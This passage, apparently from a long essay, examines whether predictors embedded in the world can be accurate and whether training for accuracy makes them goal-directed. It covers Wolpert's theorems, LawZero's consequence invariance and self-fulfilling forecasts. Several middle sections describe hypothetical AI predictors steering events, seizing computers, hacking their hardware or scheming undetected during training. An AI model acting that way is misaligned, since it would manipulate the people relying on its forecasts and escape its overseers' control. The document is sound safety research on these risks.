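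Ismael has two explanations. One is that a predictor inside the world can never know the world's complete state. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events fixes the future only if the list is complete, and an observer could collect facts forever without learning that it was. In special relativity, some events that will affect tomorrow are too far away for any signal from them to have arrived today. The other explanation is interference. Every calculation of what the box will do depends on the prediction, so the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction.

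The argument doesn't depend on ignorance of the complete state, although such ignorance does limit embedded predictors. Rummens and Cuypers grant the predictor complete knowledge, and the predictor still fails. In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) likewise argue that we don't have to deny that an all-knowing predictor is possible. They compare the puzzle to someone who claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs tomorrow, and adds that on hearing this you will decide not to. That claim is incoherent however much the speaker knows. Interference is therefore the better of Ismael's explanations, and it is close to the one Rummens and Cuypers give.

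According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Victor Gijsbers traces the limit on prediction to the halting problem rather than to embedding. The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. If one could, someone could write a contrary program that applied it to the contrary program's own code and then did the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer was "stops" and stopping if the answer was "runs forever". Gijsbers argues that a device can contradict any predictor in the same way if it can run the predictor's method. In his view, this holds even if nobody reveals the prediction, and it applies to a disembodied mind outside the universe as well as to a machine.

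Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that the halting problem concerns an unlimited future, whereas the contrary box acts at a known time. Anyone can find out what a program does in its first trillion steps by running it for that long. An argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd, discussed in *Free Agency and Determinism*, partly answers this objection. If every decision has to be made within a time *T*, a program can predict them all, but some of them will take any such program longer than *T* to predict, so a predictor inside the world would give those answers too late.

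An external predictor can take as long as it likes to predict an event at noon. A device inside the world that tried to copy its calculation would have to simulate the whole universe, including itself, and would still be calculating at noon. So the external predictor avoids this limit when the event has a deadline. But Gijsbers is right that being outside the world is not enough to predict whether a machine will ever stop, since an external predictor that followed an algorithm would also fail. Turing's proof does not cover methods that no computer can carry out, such as the predictive half of AIXI.

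Syrakos's main criticism is that the puzzle requires something physically impossible. He illustrates it with a row of dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In the nearer slot, the block props up the last domino, and in the farther one it lets the domino fall. The predictor has to announce "it will fall" by putting the block in the nearer slot and "it will stand" by putting it in the farther one. Either announcement is bound to be false, and Syrakos concludes that this has no bearing on determinism.

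Syrakos is right about determinism, but the example still describes a limit on predictors. It also supports the idea that the answer's position matters. He calls this predictor external because it isn't one of the dominoes, but its answer is a block standing among them. A spectator who didn't have to touch the block could easily predict what the last domino would do.

### Wolpert's theorems

The contrary box makes the limit easy to see, but the limit exists even without a second system to defy the predictor. Ismael imagines a predictor that displays its answers on a screen and is asked, "Is the answer that is about to appear 'no'?" If "no" appears, the correct answer was "yes", and if "yes" appears, the correct answer was "no".

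The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert turned this idea into a general theorem. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, considers the set *U* of all possible histories of the universe. Since a predictor is part of the universe, both its set-up and its answer are facts about the history *u*, so he represents it as two functions. *X*(*u*) is how somebody has set it up, including the question it has to answer, and *Y*(*u*) is the answer, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Let Γ(*u*) be any other fact about the history, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a set-up *x* such that

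$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(Y(u) = 1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u) = \gamma\bigr)$$

There must be some way to set up the device that guarantees a correct answer to whether Γ equals γ. This standard is generous, since a device that is right by accident still meets it.

The theorem is that every device has some function it can't infer. To prove it, let Γ be the device's own answer *Y* and ask whether that answer is −1. The correct reply is 1 when *Y* is −1 and −1 when *Y* is 1, so the device would need *Y* = −*Y*. This is the same contradiction as *P* = not-*P*, derived without the slip of paper or the box.

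Wolpert shows how to turn a question about a device's own answer into one about the future state of the universe. We can take every state at 11 o'clock in which the device shows "yes", and use the laws of physics to work out the set of states these become by noon. Before 11, we ask the device whether the universe at noon will be outside this set. If it shows "yes" at 11, the universe will be inside the set, so the answer is wrong. If it shows "no", the universe will be outside the set, because in classical physics two different states never turn into the same one, and the answer is again wrong.

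The theorem assumes almost nothing about physics. It doesn't rely on chaos or quantum uncertainty, and it would hold in a finite universe and for a machine more powerful than any Turing machine. It holds even if someone has programmed the correct answer into the device. Wolpert (2017) explains in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that the theorem also applies to a team of predictors with a supervisor that assigns each question to the right member, because the whole team counts as one device.

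A second theorem shows that two devices can't both infer each other's answers if any setting of one can occur with any setting of the other. In Wolpert's example, Bob has to say whether Alice is thinking "yes", while Alice has to say whether Bob is not thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong, even if both care only about being accurate.

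Wolpert says the crucial property behind these results is that the device is part of the universe it makes inferences about. That is why *Y* is a function of *u*. An external predictor's answer is not a fact about any history in *U*, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

The theorems still allow a great deal of prediction. Wolpert proves that for any single function, there is a possible device that infers it, and a second predictor may succeed where the first can't. He adds that the limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want answers about a particular set of facts. He also rejects an older claim that a prediction can't take account of the effect of someone learning it. He thinks control theory, the engineering of systems that respond to feedback, refutes that claim.

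### Does the contrary device have a goal?

The device doesn't need a goal either. It can be a two-line program that reads a prediction *p*, which is 0 or 1, and prints 1 − *p*. Rummens and Cuypers describe the device as aiming to defy predictions, but even if it had such an aim, the predictor would still have none.

We can change the wiring to test whether this program is trying to prove predictions wrong. Suppose the program controls a lamp, and a technician adds a part that reverses the signal between them. Every prediction now comes true, but the program still prints 1 − *p*. A stubborn voter who found that the voting machine reversed every vote would press the other button to get the outcome they wanted. The program favors no outcome and makes no such change.

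Somebody would normally have to write the program, perhaps out of mischief, but the same thing can happen by accident. A battery-powered instrument might have to predict whether its battery will last until noon, signaling "yes" by switching on a lamp and "no" by leaving it off. Both signals would be wrong if the lamp used enough power to drain the battery before noon, but the battery would last until evening without it.

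Some versions of the puzzle make the predictor an agent. Dzhafarov, who disagreed with Syrakos's main point in a published review, describes an all-knowing demon that tries to predict whether it will move or stay put in an hour. The demon knows that it can go against whatever it predicts, so it never reaches a prediction. If it couldn't choose what to do, nothing would stop it from predicting its own movements. The instrument with the lamp makes no such choice. If its designers gave it a different signal, such as a small paper flag that took almost no power to raise, it could answer the same question correctly.

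## Is a predictor just an agent whose goal is accuracy?

The instrument with the lamp doesn't choose anything, but there is an argument that any predictor people rely on does. Giving an answer is an act, because it changes what people do next. An accuracy score ranks the possible results of that act, as a utility function does. On this view, an embedded predictor is an embedded agent with an unusual goal and needs no separate category.

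The argument moves from how somebody grades a system to what the system is trying to do. Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting that you will lose a match from deciding to throw it. In both cases you expect to lose. But if your opponent turned up with a sprained ankle, you would have to revise the prediction, whereas you could still carry out the decision just by playing worse.

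When people say that a predictor's goal is accuracy, they may mean any of three things:

- Training selected the system because its answers were accurate.
- The system represents accuracy as an aim, so something inside it stands for being right and guides what it does.
- The system picks answers for their effects on accuracy, so it would give a different answer if that made the world easier to predict.

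A predictor can be selected for accuracy, want to be accurate, or choose its answers for their effects, and each can be true without the others. A statistician fitting a straight line to house prices selects the line with the smallest errors, but the line has no aims. A forecaster on a remote island may badly want to be right about the weather but have no way to influence it. An app that forecasts how busy bars will be might try announcements at random and keep whichever scored best. It could end up announcing that every bar will be packed, because people go where they expect a crowd. The app would then be choosing answers for their effects, although it stores only a table of past scores.

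Picking answers for their effects is the only thing that makes a system goal-directed. A system that represented accuracy as an aim might start picking answers this way once it had the chance. Being selected for accuracy is a much weaker condition, since every trained predictor meets it.

### From selection to steering

The online post *Predictors as Agents* argues that selection for accuracy is enough to produce steering. Its example is a model that receives video from a camera in an AI laboratory and is trained to predict what the camera will later record. The researchers consult the model before they hire people or choose projects, so its forecasts change what happens in the laboratory. An accurate forecast therefore has to be one that is still true after the researchers have read it. There may be several such forecasts, some easier to get right than others, and the post concludes that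 the model will give the one on which it scores best.

Suppose Alice and Bob work in the laboratory and each suspects the other of plotting. Bob looks up the model's prediction about Alice. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumors about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace, and she supports him. Either prediction would come true, so the model would pick whichever future is simpler to predict. Proper scoring rules allow this because they can rate one self-consistent prediction above another, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld and Treutlein, 2023) shows.

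An update at the top of the post withdraws the argument. Suppose the model predicts the quarrel 70 per cent of the time and the reconciliation 30 per cent of the time, and each prediction comes true. Then 70 per cent of the events it learns from are quarrels. Training will make its predictions of both outcomes more accurate, but it won't make the model predict reconciliations more often, even if they are easier to get right. The proportions might still drift because the learning method favors simpler answers, but this would not be optimization for a better score.

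The original argument left out that training can make a forecaster accurate without leading it to the answer that scores best. As a smaller example, suppose a festival sells out with probability 0.9 if a forecaster announces a chance above 0.3, because people hurry to buy tickets, and otherwise never sells out. Announcing 0.9 and announcing 0 are both self-consistent. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for announcing 0.9 and zero for announcing 0, so a forecaster that picked answers for their effects on accuracy would announce 0, and the festival would never sell out. Now suppose the forecaster starts at 0.5, and after each festival its trainers move the answer slightly towards what happened. The festival sells out nine times in ten, so the answer climbs to about 0.9 and stays there.

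The difference is easy to write down. Let *f*(*m*) be the probability of a sell-out after the forecaster has announced *m*. Training on the results changes the answer *p* to reduce

$$(p - f(m))^2 + f(m)\,(1 - f(m))$$

while *m*, the announcement that produced the data, stays as it was. With *m* at 0.5, the best *p* is 0.9. An agent that wanted a good score would instead reduce

$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1 - f(p))$$

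where changing *p* also changes the festival, and the best *p* is 0. A reader makes the same distinction in general form in the comments on another post, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, and adds that nobody is likely to train a predictor on the second quantity. It is much harder to optimise, because the trainer would have to work out how each change to the predictor alters the world.

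In Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a mathematician makes this point about a prediction machine. An intern worries that several prophecies would each come true if the machine announced them, so it will have to choose between them somehow. The mathematician answers that training always moves the machine's output towards what it should have said, given what happened, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward. A machine trained in the first way may never settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, and could keep cycling through different predictions. Other characters disagree, and Demski doesn't fully endorse any of them.

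It also matters whether the right answer exists before the system guesses it. Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that when the answer already exists, as with a missing word in an old newspaper, training gives the system no incentive to influence it. But a system trained by checking its forecasts against later events can learn that some forecasts make themselves come true.

But Byrnes warned that even a harmless training objective doesn't rule out bad effects. Researchers might overlook a way that a harmful behavior helps in training, or the behavior might be simple enough to arise by chance. Critics added that a scheming system might be the simplest one that fits the data, in which case training could find it without rewarding its schemes. Byrnes thought that a system that couldn't plan would be simpler and predict just as well, but he wasn't certain.

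### Would planning come with generality?

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* reaches the same conclusion as *Predictors as Agents* by a different argument. The post uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that pursues an objective as an expected-utility maximiser would, considering every way of achieving it. If the objective is to predict what a camera will show, the most accurate system would take control of the camera and feed itself a blank picture forever.

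The post then considers some remedies. Designers could ask the system what would have happened if it had given no answer, and have it optimize only for the current question. That would remove the incentive to influence the world through its answers, but the system might still influence the world in other ways, such as by hacking the computer it runs on. Designers could also train it on a fixed dataset and never act on its outputs during training, so that it has no chance to learn manipulation.

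According to the post, this would probably not be enough. A sufficiently general system would know that people will act on its answers after training. It would already be making thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to and which calculations to pursue, and training would have made those decisions serve accuracy. If it then became able to seize more computers, the natural generalisation would be to do so to improve its accuracy.

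This is an argument that a general predictor would represent accuracy as an aim, or behave as if it did. The weak step is the move from directing its own calculations to acting on the outside world. Choosing what to focus on improves an answer by improving the reasoning behind it. In training on a fixed dataset, no choice ever helped by changing what the system had to predict, so the system could learn to direct its reasoning without learning to make the world easier to predict.

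The post tentatively offers its conclusion as a default assumption. A commenter objected that ordinary training would remove such planning early on, because a system that couldn't yet reliably tell whether it was still in training would sometimes wrongly conclude that it wasn't. It would then give up some accuracy to influence the world, and training would weaken whatever had caused the error.

The reply was that a system too limited to influence anything would behave just like a harmless predictor, so training could not tell them apart until it was too late. But as the commenter pointed out, training cannot detect any behavior that appears only afterwards. A system could predict well in training and then output nothing but a picture of a paperclip. We still need a reason to think planning is more likely than the paperclip. Generality is a possible explanation, because a system that can predict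 planners must understand planning, but understanding planning is different from using it to choose its own answers.

*A case for LLMs as self-predictors*, a more recent post, takes a related view of language models, treating them as systems that seek to minimise prediction error relative to their models of the world. Their outputs, and what other software does with them, become actions in a control loop between the model and its environment. A system in such a loop can reduce its errors by changing either its forecasts or the world, but the loop alone doesn't determine which it will do. The festival forecaster, for example, is also in a loop with the ticket buyers, but its training only ever changed the forecast.

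### Steering without an aim

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that Demski's machine would not look for self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include a box that makes accurate predictions, but the machine would have no special reason to treat that box as itself. People likewise have to study brains to learn how they work, even though they are brains. If the machine didn't identify itself with the box, it couldn't choose an answer for its effects, because it wouldn't recognise them as effects of its own answer.

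John_Maxwell offered a prize for the best objection and gave it to a commenter called Bunthut, whose example doesn't require the machine to recognise itself. Suppose the machine has formed the crude belief that the metal box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. The box's answer will affect how well they protect the records, and so whether the records survive. If the records seem unsafe, they will also keep more on paper and need more paperclips. The machine therefore expects the box to announce the lowest probability that would prove correct once announced. Since the machine believes this probability is correct, it gives it as its answer, and the answer turns out to be correct because of how the person responds to it.

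The machine has a belief about a box, and the belief is true because the machine holds it. The machine doesn't want paperclips or choose the answer to improve its accuracy, but to an outsider it would look as if it were steering the world towards paperclips. The follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, suggests asking what will happen if people take a particular action. This would help if the forecast couldn't affect the result once the action was specified.

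Demski described a milder case in the discussion of the dualist machine. A person often asks a predictor to forecast their own behavior, and tends to do what it says. Their behavior becomes more regular and the predictor learns this, including which forecasts work best as suggestions. Over time the person and the predictor settle into a stable pattern, as if something had been searching for it. This is a reason to be careful with predictors, but it doesn't make the predictor an agent with a goal.

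### LawZero's three pillars of agency

LawZero's answer to the objection starts from a definition of agency, which Fornasiere and colleagues treat as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A bathroom scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal, and to act on that preference. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge efficiently and reason with it. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

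On this definition, the objection is right that answering is an act, since any answer that people use is an affordance, although a narrow one. Whether accuracy is a goal remains in dispute. Fornasiere and colleagues also require a goal to have a real alternative, such as its opposite. Winning at chess meets this requirement because someone could build a chess engine that tried to lose.

Whether wanting to be accurate is a goal in this sense depends on whether the system would exchange one future for another to be more accurate. Someone who would rather say "rain" than "dry" on a rainy day doesn't thereby prefer rain to sunshine. A desire for accuracy can favor one outcome over another only when the answers affect what happens. At the festival, for example, a forecaster that wanted the best score would prefer that tickets go unsold.

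In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, two theories fit all past observations equally well. The Scientist AI would average over them and do nothing more, but an agent whose goal was accuracy would have a reason to run an experiment that could distinguish them, and perhaps to acquire the equipment for it.

They argue that both the starting point and the target of training are harmless for such a system. The network starts with random settings, which are unlikely to contain a persistent goal because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices. The target is an idealised scientist who only wants to understand. The danger is that the network acquires goals during training. Consequence invariance is supposed to prevent this by cutting off any training signal about the effects of the network's answers.

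### Consequence invariance on a small example

Bengio and colleagues make this idea precise with what they call consequence shuffling. They begin with all possible worlds, each complete with a past and a future, and the prior probability of every event. A shuffle σ rearranges the worlds in a reversible way. It must leave the past as it was, and the prior probability of every event must equal that of the event it becomes. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

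$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

where σ*y* is the statement that *y* becomes after the shuffle.

Suppose a town will draw one of ten equally likely tickets tomorrow to decide where to build a bridge. Tickets 1 to 7 put it in the east and tickets 8 to 10 in the west. Swapping ticket 1 with ticket 10 is a shuffle, as long as the bridge's location changes with the ticket. An invariant predictor must therefore give these two tickets the same probability, and likewise for every other pair. If its probabilities add up properly, each ticket gets 0.1 and the east gets 0.7.

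A predictor that gave ticket 10 a probability of 0.15 because it favored the west would fail this test. The test doesn't require the east and the west to be equally likely, because no shuffle can swap seven tickets with three. It doesn't require accuracy either, since a predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would pass.

The posterior always passes, which Bengio and colleagues prove in a few lines. The posterior probability of *y* given *x* is a ratio of two prior probabilities: that of *y*, *x* and the data together, divided by that of *x* and the data. A shuffle doesn't affect the data, because they belong to the past, and it preserves prior probabilities by definition:

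$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y,\, \sigma x,\, D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x,\, D_n)} = \frac{P_0(y,\, x,\, D_n)}{P_0(x,\, D_n)} = P_n(y \mid x)$$

A real network will almost certainly fail the requirement at the start of training, because its random errors will be lopsided. The requirement therefore applies to the training. The objective must give a predictor and its shuffled version the same loss, and each training step must treat them alike. An objective that rewarded western bridges would break this rule. Suppose one predictor's answers tend to lead to ticket 1 and an equally good predictor's answers tend to lead to ticket 10, and the objective gives the second a lower loss because of where the bridge ends up. Swapping the tickets would reverse that ranking, but an invariant objective has to rank them the same way after the swap.

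The bridge example is easy because a prediction there doesn't need to affect the draw. Bengio and colleagues give a harder case, in which a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. In simplified form, the probability of a step to the right is whatever the predictor announces, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the marker without giving a false probability. To bring it to +10, the predictor would announce 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right.

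If the prior treats left and right alike, exchanging them is a shuffle, so an invariant predictor that announces 3/4 at +5 must announce 1/4 at −5 and 1/2 at 0. It can't move the marker to +10 from every starting point, because any pull towards +10 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −10 on the other.

The mirror swap still allows some steering. A rule that always pulls the marker back to 0 satisfies it, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because 0 is its own mirror image. So does a rule that pulls the marker towards whichever of +10 and −10 is nearer. In a variant where the numbers run around a circle and the marker starts at a random position, all positions are interchangeable, so an invariant predictor can't drive the marker to any particular one. The amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has and whether the predictor's language can describe them.

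The mirror test can miss a predictor that steers for accuracy. Announcing 3/4 or 1/4 carries an expected Brier penalty of about 0.19, against 0.25 for 1/2. A predictor that steered for a better score would therefore avoid 1/2, and everywhere except at 0 it could do so while still treating left and right alike. Other shuffles might rule this out, since the definition also covers exchanges between equally probable self-consistent answers. But a preference for predictable futures is harder to detect than a preference for the west, because it need not favor either side of a swap.

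### The ban on feedback

The formal definition comes with a plainer rule that nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. This rules out reinforcement learning on the results of forecasts. It also forbids developers from releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, since that version might have caused the events it forecast. Developers must instead compare versions on the fixed dataset. They may include later events in a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

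The Predictor still has to learn what its answers would cause. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training it on questions of the form "If you were to answer *q*, how probable would *Y* be?" It answers for many values of *q*, none of which has to be the answer it would really give. In the festival case, it would learn that an announcement above 0.3 leads to a sell-out with probability 0.9 and that a lower one never does. The Predictor's task would end there, and the Scaffold would decide what to announce. But Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

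Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to stop forecasts from distorting beliefs. They would split the training objective into one part for explaining the past and one for predicting the future, and prevent errors in the second part from changing the beliefs learned in the first. Otherwise a system might adopt a theory of the past because of what it implied about the future. They have not yet shown that this design meets their formal definition, and exactly how that definition relates to this restriction is also unsettled.

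If LawZero enforces the ban, the argument in *Predictors as Agents* no longer applies, because training would never compare self-consistent answers by the scores they received in the world. The ban doesn't affect the argument from generality, which is already about training on a fixed dataset. Against that argument, LawZero relies on a separate claim that dangerous predictors are too rare for training to reach by accident.

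LawZero's approach has other gaps. Invariance is relative to the prior, so if the prior gave western tickets extra weight for no good reason, the posterior would inherit the bias and still satisfy invariance. Invariance is also hard to check from outside, because showing a violation requires finding a suitable shuffle. Selection can also continue after training ends. If several companies sold predictors and customers kept buying the ones whose forecasts came true, their choices would select for self-fulfilling forecasts even if every company had trained its predictor by the rules.

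### Does probability itself assume a chooser?

A deeper version of the objection applies even to an ideal posterior. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The argument is about bets, and a bet requires someone who chooses whether to take it.

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. They should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out one dollar, so the buyer loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability is vulnerable to a set of bets like this.

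A predictor that never bets and doesn't want money has nothing to lose. Some philosophers reply that the bets only reveal an existing inconsistency, which is that the buyer values a guaranteed dollar at $1.20. This reply removes the bookmaker but still requires someone who values dollars.

The philosopher James Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) gives an argument that uses distance from the truth instead of financial loss. Under the Brier score, assigning 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain gives a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Assigning 0.5 to each gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so those probabilities are closer to the truth in either case.

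A graph with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of no rain on the other shows why. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pairs that add up to one lie on the straight line between them. For any point off the line, the nearest point on the line is closer to both ends. The same holds for any finite set of statements. For any probabilities that break the laws, some alternative that obeys them is closer to the truth, whatever the truth is. Later theorems extended the result to other proper scoring rules. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that updating by Bayes' rule gives the best expected accuracy.

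This may seem only to rename the chooser. Richard Pettigrew, who built a general theory of rational belief on Joyce's idea, openly borrows from decision theory, replacing actions with possible sets of probabilities and utility with accuracy. He also borrows its rule against choosing an option that does worse than another in every case, which is a rule for agents that make choices.

An example from Greaves shows what happens if we take the borrowing literally. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. If she is certain that there is, each will toss a coin to decide. If she believes the truth, she can do no better than give each of the ten a 50% chance of coming out, and her expected Brier penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies what she sees, her penalty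 is 1 for that belief and 0 for the other ten, because she can be certain that they will come out. The total is lower, so someone who chose beliefs to maximise accuracy would believe that there is no child.

Most people find this absurd as an account of rational belief. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein replied in 2019 that we should distinguish evaluating a state of belief from evaluating the act of adopting it. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so we should judge Emily's by how well they do that, not by how many children they bring out of the summerhouse. The two penalty formulas for the festival differ in the same way. One measures an answer against the world that an earlier announcement produced, and the other also counts the answer's own effect on the world.

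Joyce's argument doesn't require the predictor to choose anything if we read it as an evaluation. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 is closer to the truth than 0.6 and 0.6 whether or not anyone picks it, just as one map can be closer to the shape of a coastline than another. Someone still has to care which map is better, but that can be the person who commissions the map. For a trained predictor, the designers choose what the training objective will measure.

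The argument works only if the truth doesn't depend on which answer is given. Whether it rains doesn't depend on which pair of probabilities somebody writes down, so the weather meets this condition. But the festival forecast affects the chance of a sell-out. Announcing 0.9 and announcing 0 lead to different chances, and each announcement is correct about the chance it creates.

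## What is left of decision theory when nothing is being maximised?

A forecaster whose announcements change events, like the one at the festival, has to know what each possible announcement would lead to, just as a decision-maker has to know what each possible action would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant describe the usual task of decision theory as requiring a function from actions to results and an instruction to pick the action with the best result. A pure predictor doesn't need the instruction, but it may still need the function, which is the source of most of an embedded reasoner's problems.

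### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It should obviously take the ten. To compare the two, it has to work out what would happen if it took the five, which is difficult if it knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't. Let *A* be the event that it takes the five, and *B* any result, such as ending up with five dollars. The standard formula for the probability of *B* given *A* is

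$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which has no value.

An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can fail in a stranger way. Suppose it spends a long time looking for proofs about how much money each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the five would bring more, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This rule can fail because, in logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first half is false. Let *S* be the sentence "If I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0."

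1. If there is a proof of *S*, the agent will find it and take the five.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. A proof of *S* would therefore make *S* true, and the agent can prove this.
4. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove that a proof of *S* would make *S* true can also prove *S*.
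5. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't correct it, and a little uncertainty often doesn't either. An agent might be nearly certain that it will go left, and believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The probability of disaster given that it goes right is now well defined, but it is the probability of disaster for a damaged agent. An agent that always goes left for this reason is mistaken and will never find out.

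### The predictor's version

A predictor faces the same problem when it has to estimate what would happen if it published some forecast *q* that it will not publish. Suppose it must publish either 0.1 or 0.9 as the probability that a bank will fail. Depositors will read the figure, and whichever one is published will turn out to be correct. If the predictor assigns probability 1 to publishing 0.1, the probability of failure given that it publishes 0.9 is again 0/0.

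The spurious proof carries over too. Suppose the program publishes 0.1 if it can prove that 0.1 would be correct and that the risk after publishing 0.9 would be zero, and publishes 0.9 otherwise. It will find such a proof by the same five steps and publish 0.1.

The agent loses five dollars by its mistake, but the predictor loses nothing by being wrong about what publishing 0.9 would have done. The figure it did publish is correct, so no accuracy score would reveal the error. The error matters only to someone who wants to know the effect of publishing 0.9, such as the person deciding which figure to publish.

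One remedy for agents is to act at random now and then and see what happens. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate a weakness of this with someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go well, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but being someone who steals would go badly. A predictor that occasionally published a random figure would have a similar problem. Printing an invented 0.9 in an otherwise reliable newspaper might ruin a bank, and it would show only how depositors respond to a figure they trust, not how they would respond if the newspaper often printed such figures.

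Bengio and colleagues instead treat an announcement as an intervention, written do(answer = *q*). Suppose the predictor has seen accounts that the public hasn't. An outsider who learned that it had published 0.9 would have evidence of a shortfall in the accounts. Setting the figure to 0.9 from outside provides no such evidence, because it doesn't create a shortfall in accounts drawn up last year. The intervention may therefore change the probabilities of later events but not of earlier ones. It also avoids the 0/0, because it replaces the process that picks the figure instead of looking for cases in which that process picks 0.9.

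The question is easier to define for a predictor than for an agent. Demski and Garrabrant observe that decision problems look simple from outside because whoever describes them has already left the agent's action open. In the Scientist AI design, the choice really is made outside the Predictor. The Scaffold picks the figure, and the Predictor only predicts what would follow from it. The Predictor still needs a way to answer the question, and Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Nobody has tested whether lessons from toy cases would carry over to a bank.

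### Why threats and commitments drop out

Suppose a speculator threatens to start a run on the bank unless the predictor publishes a risk below 0.05. An agent that wanted the bank to survive might give in. The predictor has no preferences about outcomes, so it treats the threat only as information about what will follow each announcement. That information may still change which figures would be correct. If the Scaffold picks figures to avoid harm, the speculator can pressure it, so extortion is still a problem for whichever part of the system has preferences.

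The problem of commitment also disappears when nothing is being maximised, for a similar reason. In the card game with Alice and Bob, Alice loses *p*² dollars when Bob assigns probability *p* to her card being high. Showing only low cards costs her 50 cents on average, because Bob then knows that a hidden card is high, while never showing her card costs her 25 cents. Under updateless decision theory, Alice follows the policy she would have committed to before seeing her card, so she hides even a low card. She accepts a loss she could have avoided by showing it, because the same policy would have reduced her loss if the card had been high.

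Such a trade requires someone who cares about losses in both cases. A predictor has no reason to give a worse answer about today's card because of what would have happened with a different card. Its designers write the rule it uses to choose between several correct answers, and that rule is the closest thing it has to a commitment.

### Answers that stay correct

To find the answers that stay correct, we need the reaction function *f*, which gives the probability *f*(*p*) of the event once somebody has announced *p*. An answer is self-consistent if

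$$f(p) = p$$

For tomorrow's weather, *f* is constant because forecasts don't affect the weather, so the only self-consistent answer is the ordinary probability. When people react to the forecast, it isn't obvious that a self-consistent answer exists.

Social scientists argued for decades about whether public predictions of social events could be correct. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the dispute to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that they could not, and to Popper, who named the influence of a prediction on its subject the Oedipus effect. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered with a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, which implies that any continuous function from probabilities to probabilities leaves at least one of them unchanged.

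For a single probability, a graph is enough to prove this. A self-consistent answer is a point where the curve *f* meets the diagonal line on which announcement and outcome are equal. At *p* = 0 the curve can't be below the diagonal, and at *p* = 1 it can't be above it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this to questions with any finite number of possible answers.

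The proof fails if *f* jumps. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the published risk is at least 0.5, and the bank fails with probability 0.05 if rescued and 0.8 if not. Publishing a figure below 0.5 makes the actual risk 0.8, and publishing 0.5 or more makes it 0.05, so no published figure is correct. The box that did the opposite of every prediction is an extreme case of this. If the regulator rescued the bank 40 per cent of the time when the figure was exactly 0.5, the risk would be 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.5, so that figure would be self-consistent. Reflective oracles, theoretical devices that answer questions about programs that consult them, use randomness in much the same way.

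Brouwer's theorem doesn't determine how many self-consistent answers there are. If a change in the announcement always changes the risk by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change, there is exactly one answer. If *f* is steeper than that in places, there may be several.

### A bank with three correct answers

Suppose depositors react to the published risk of failure so that

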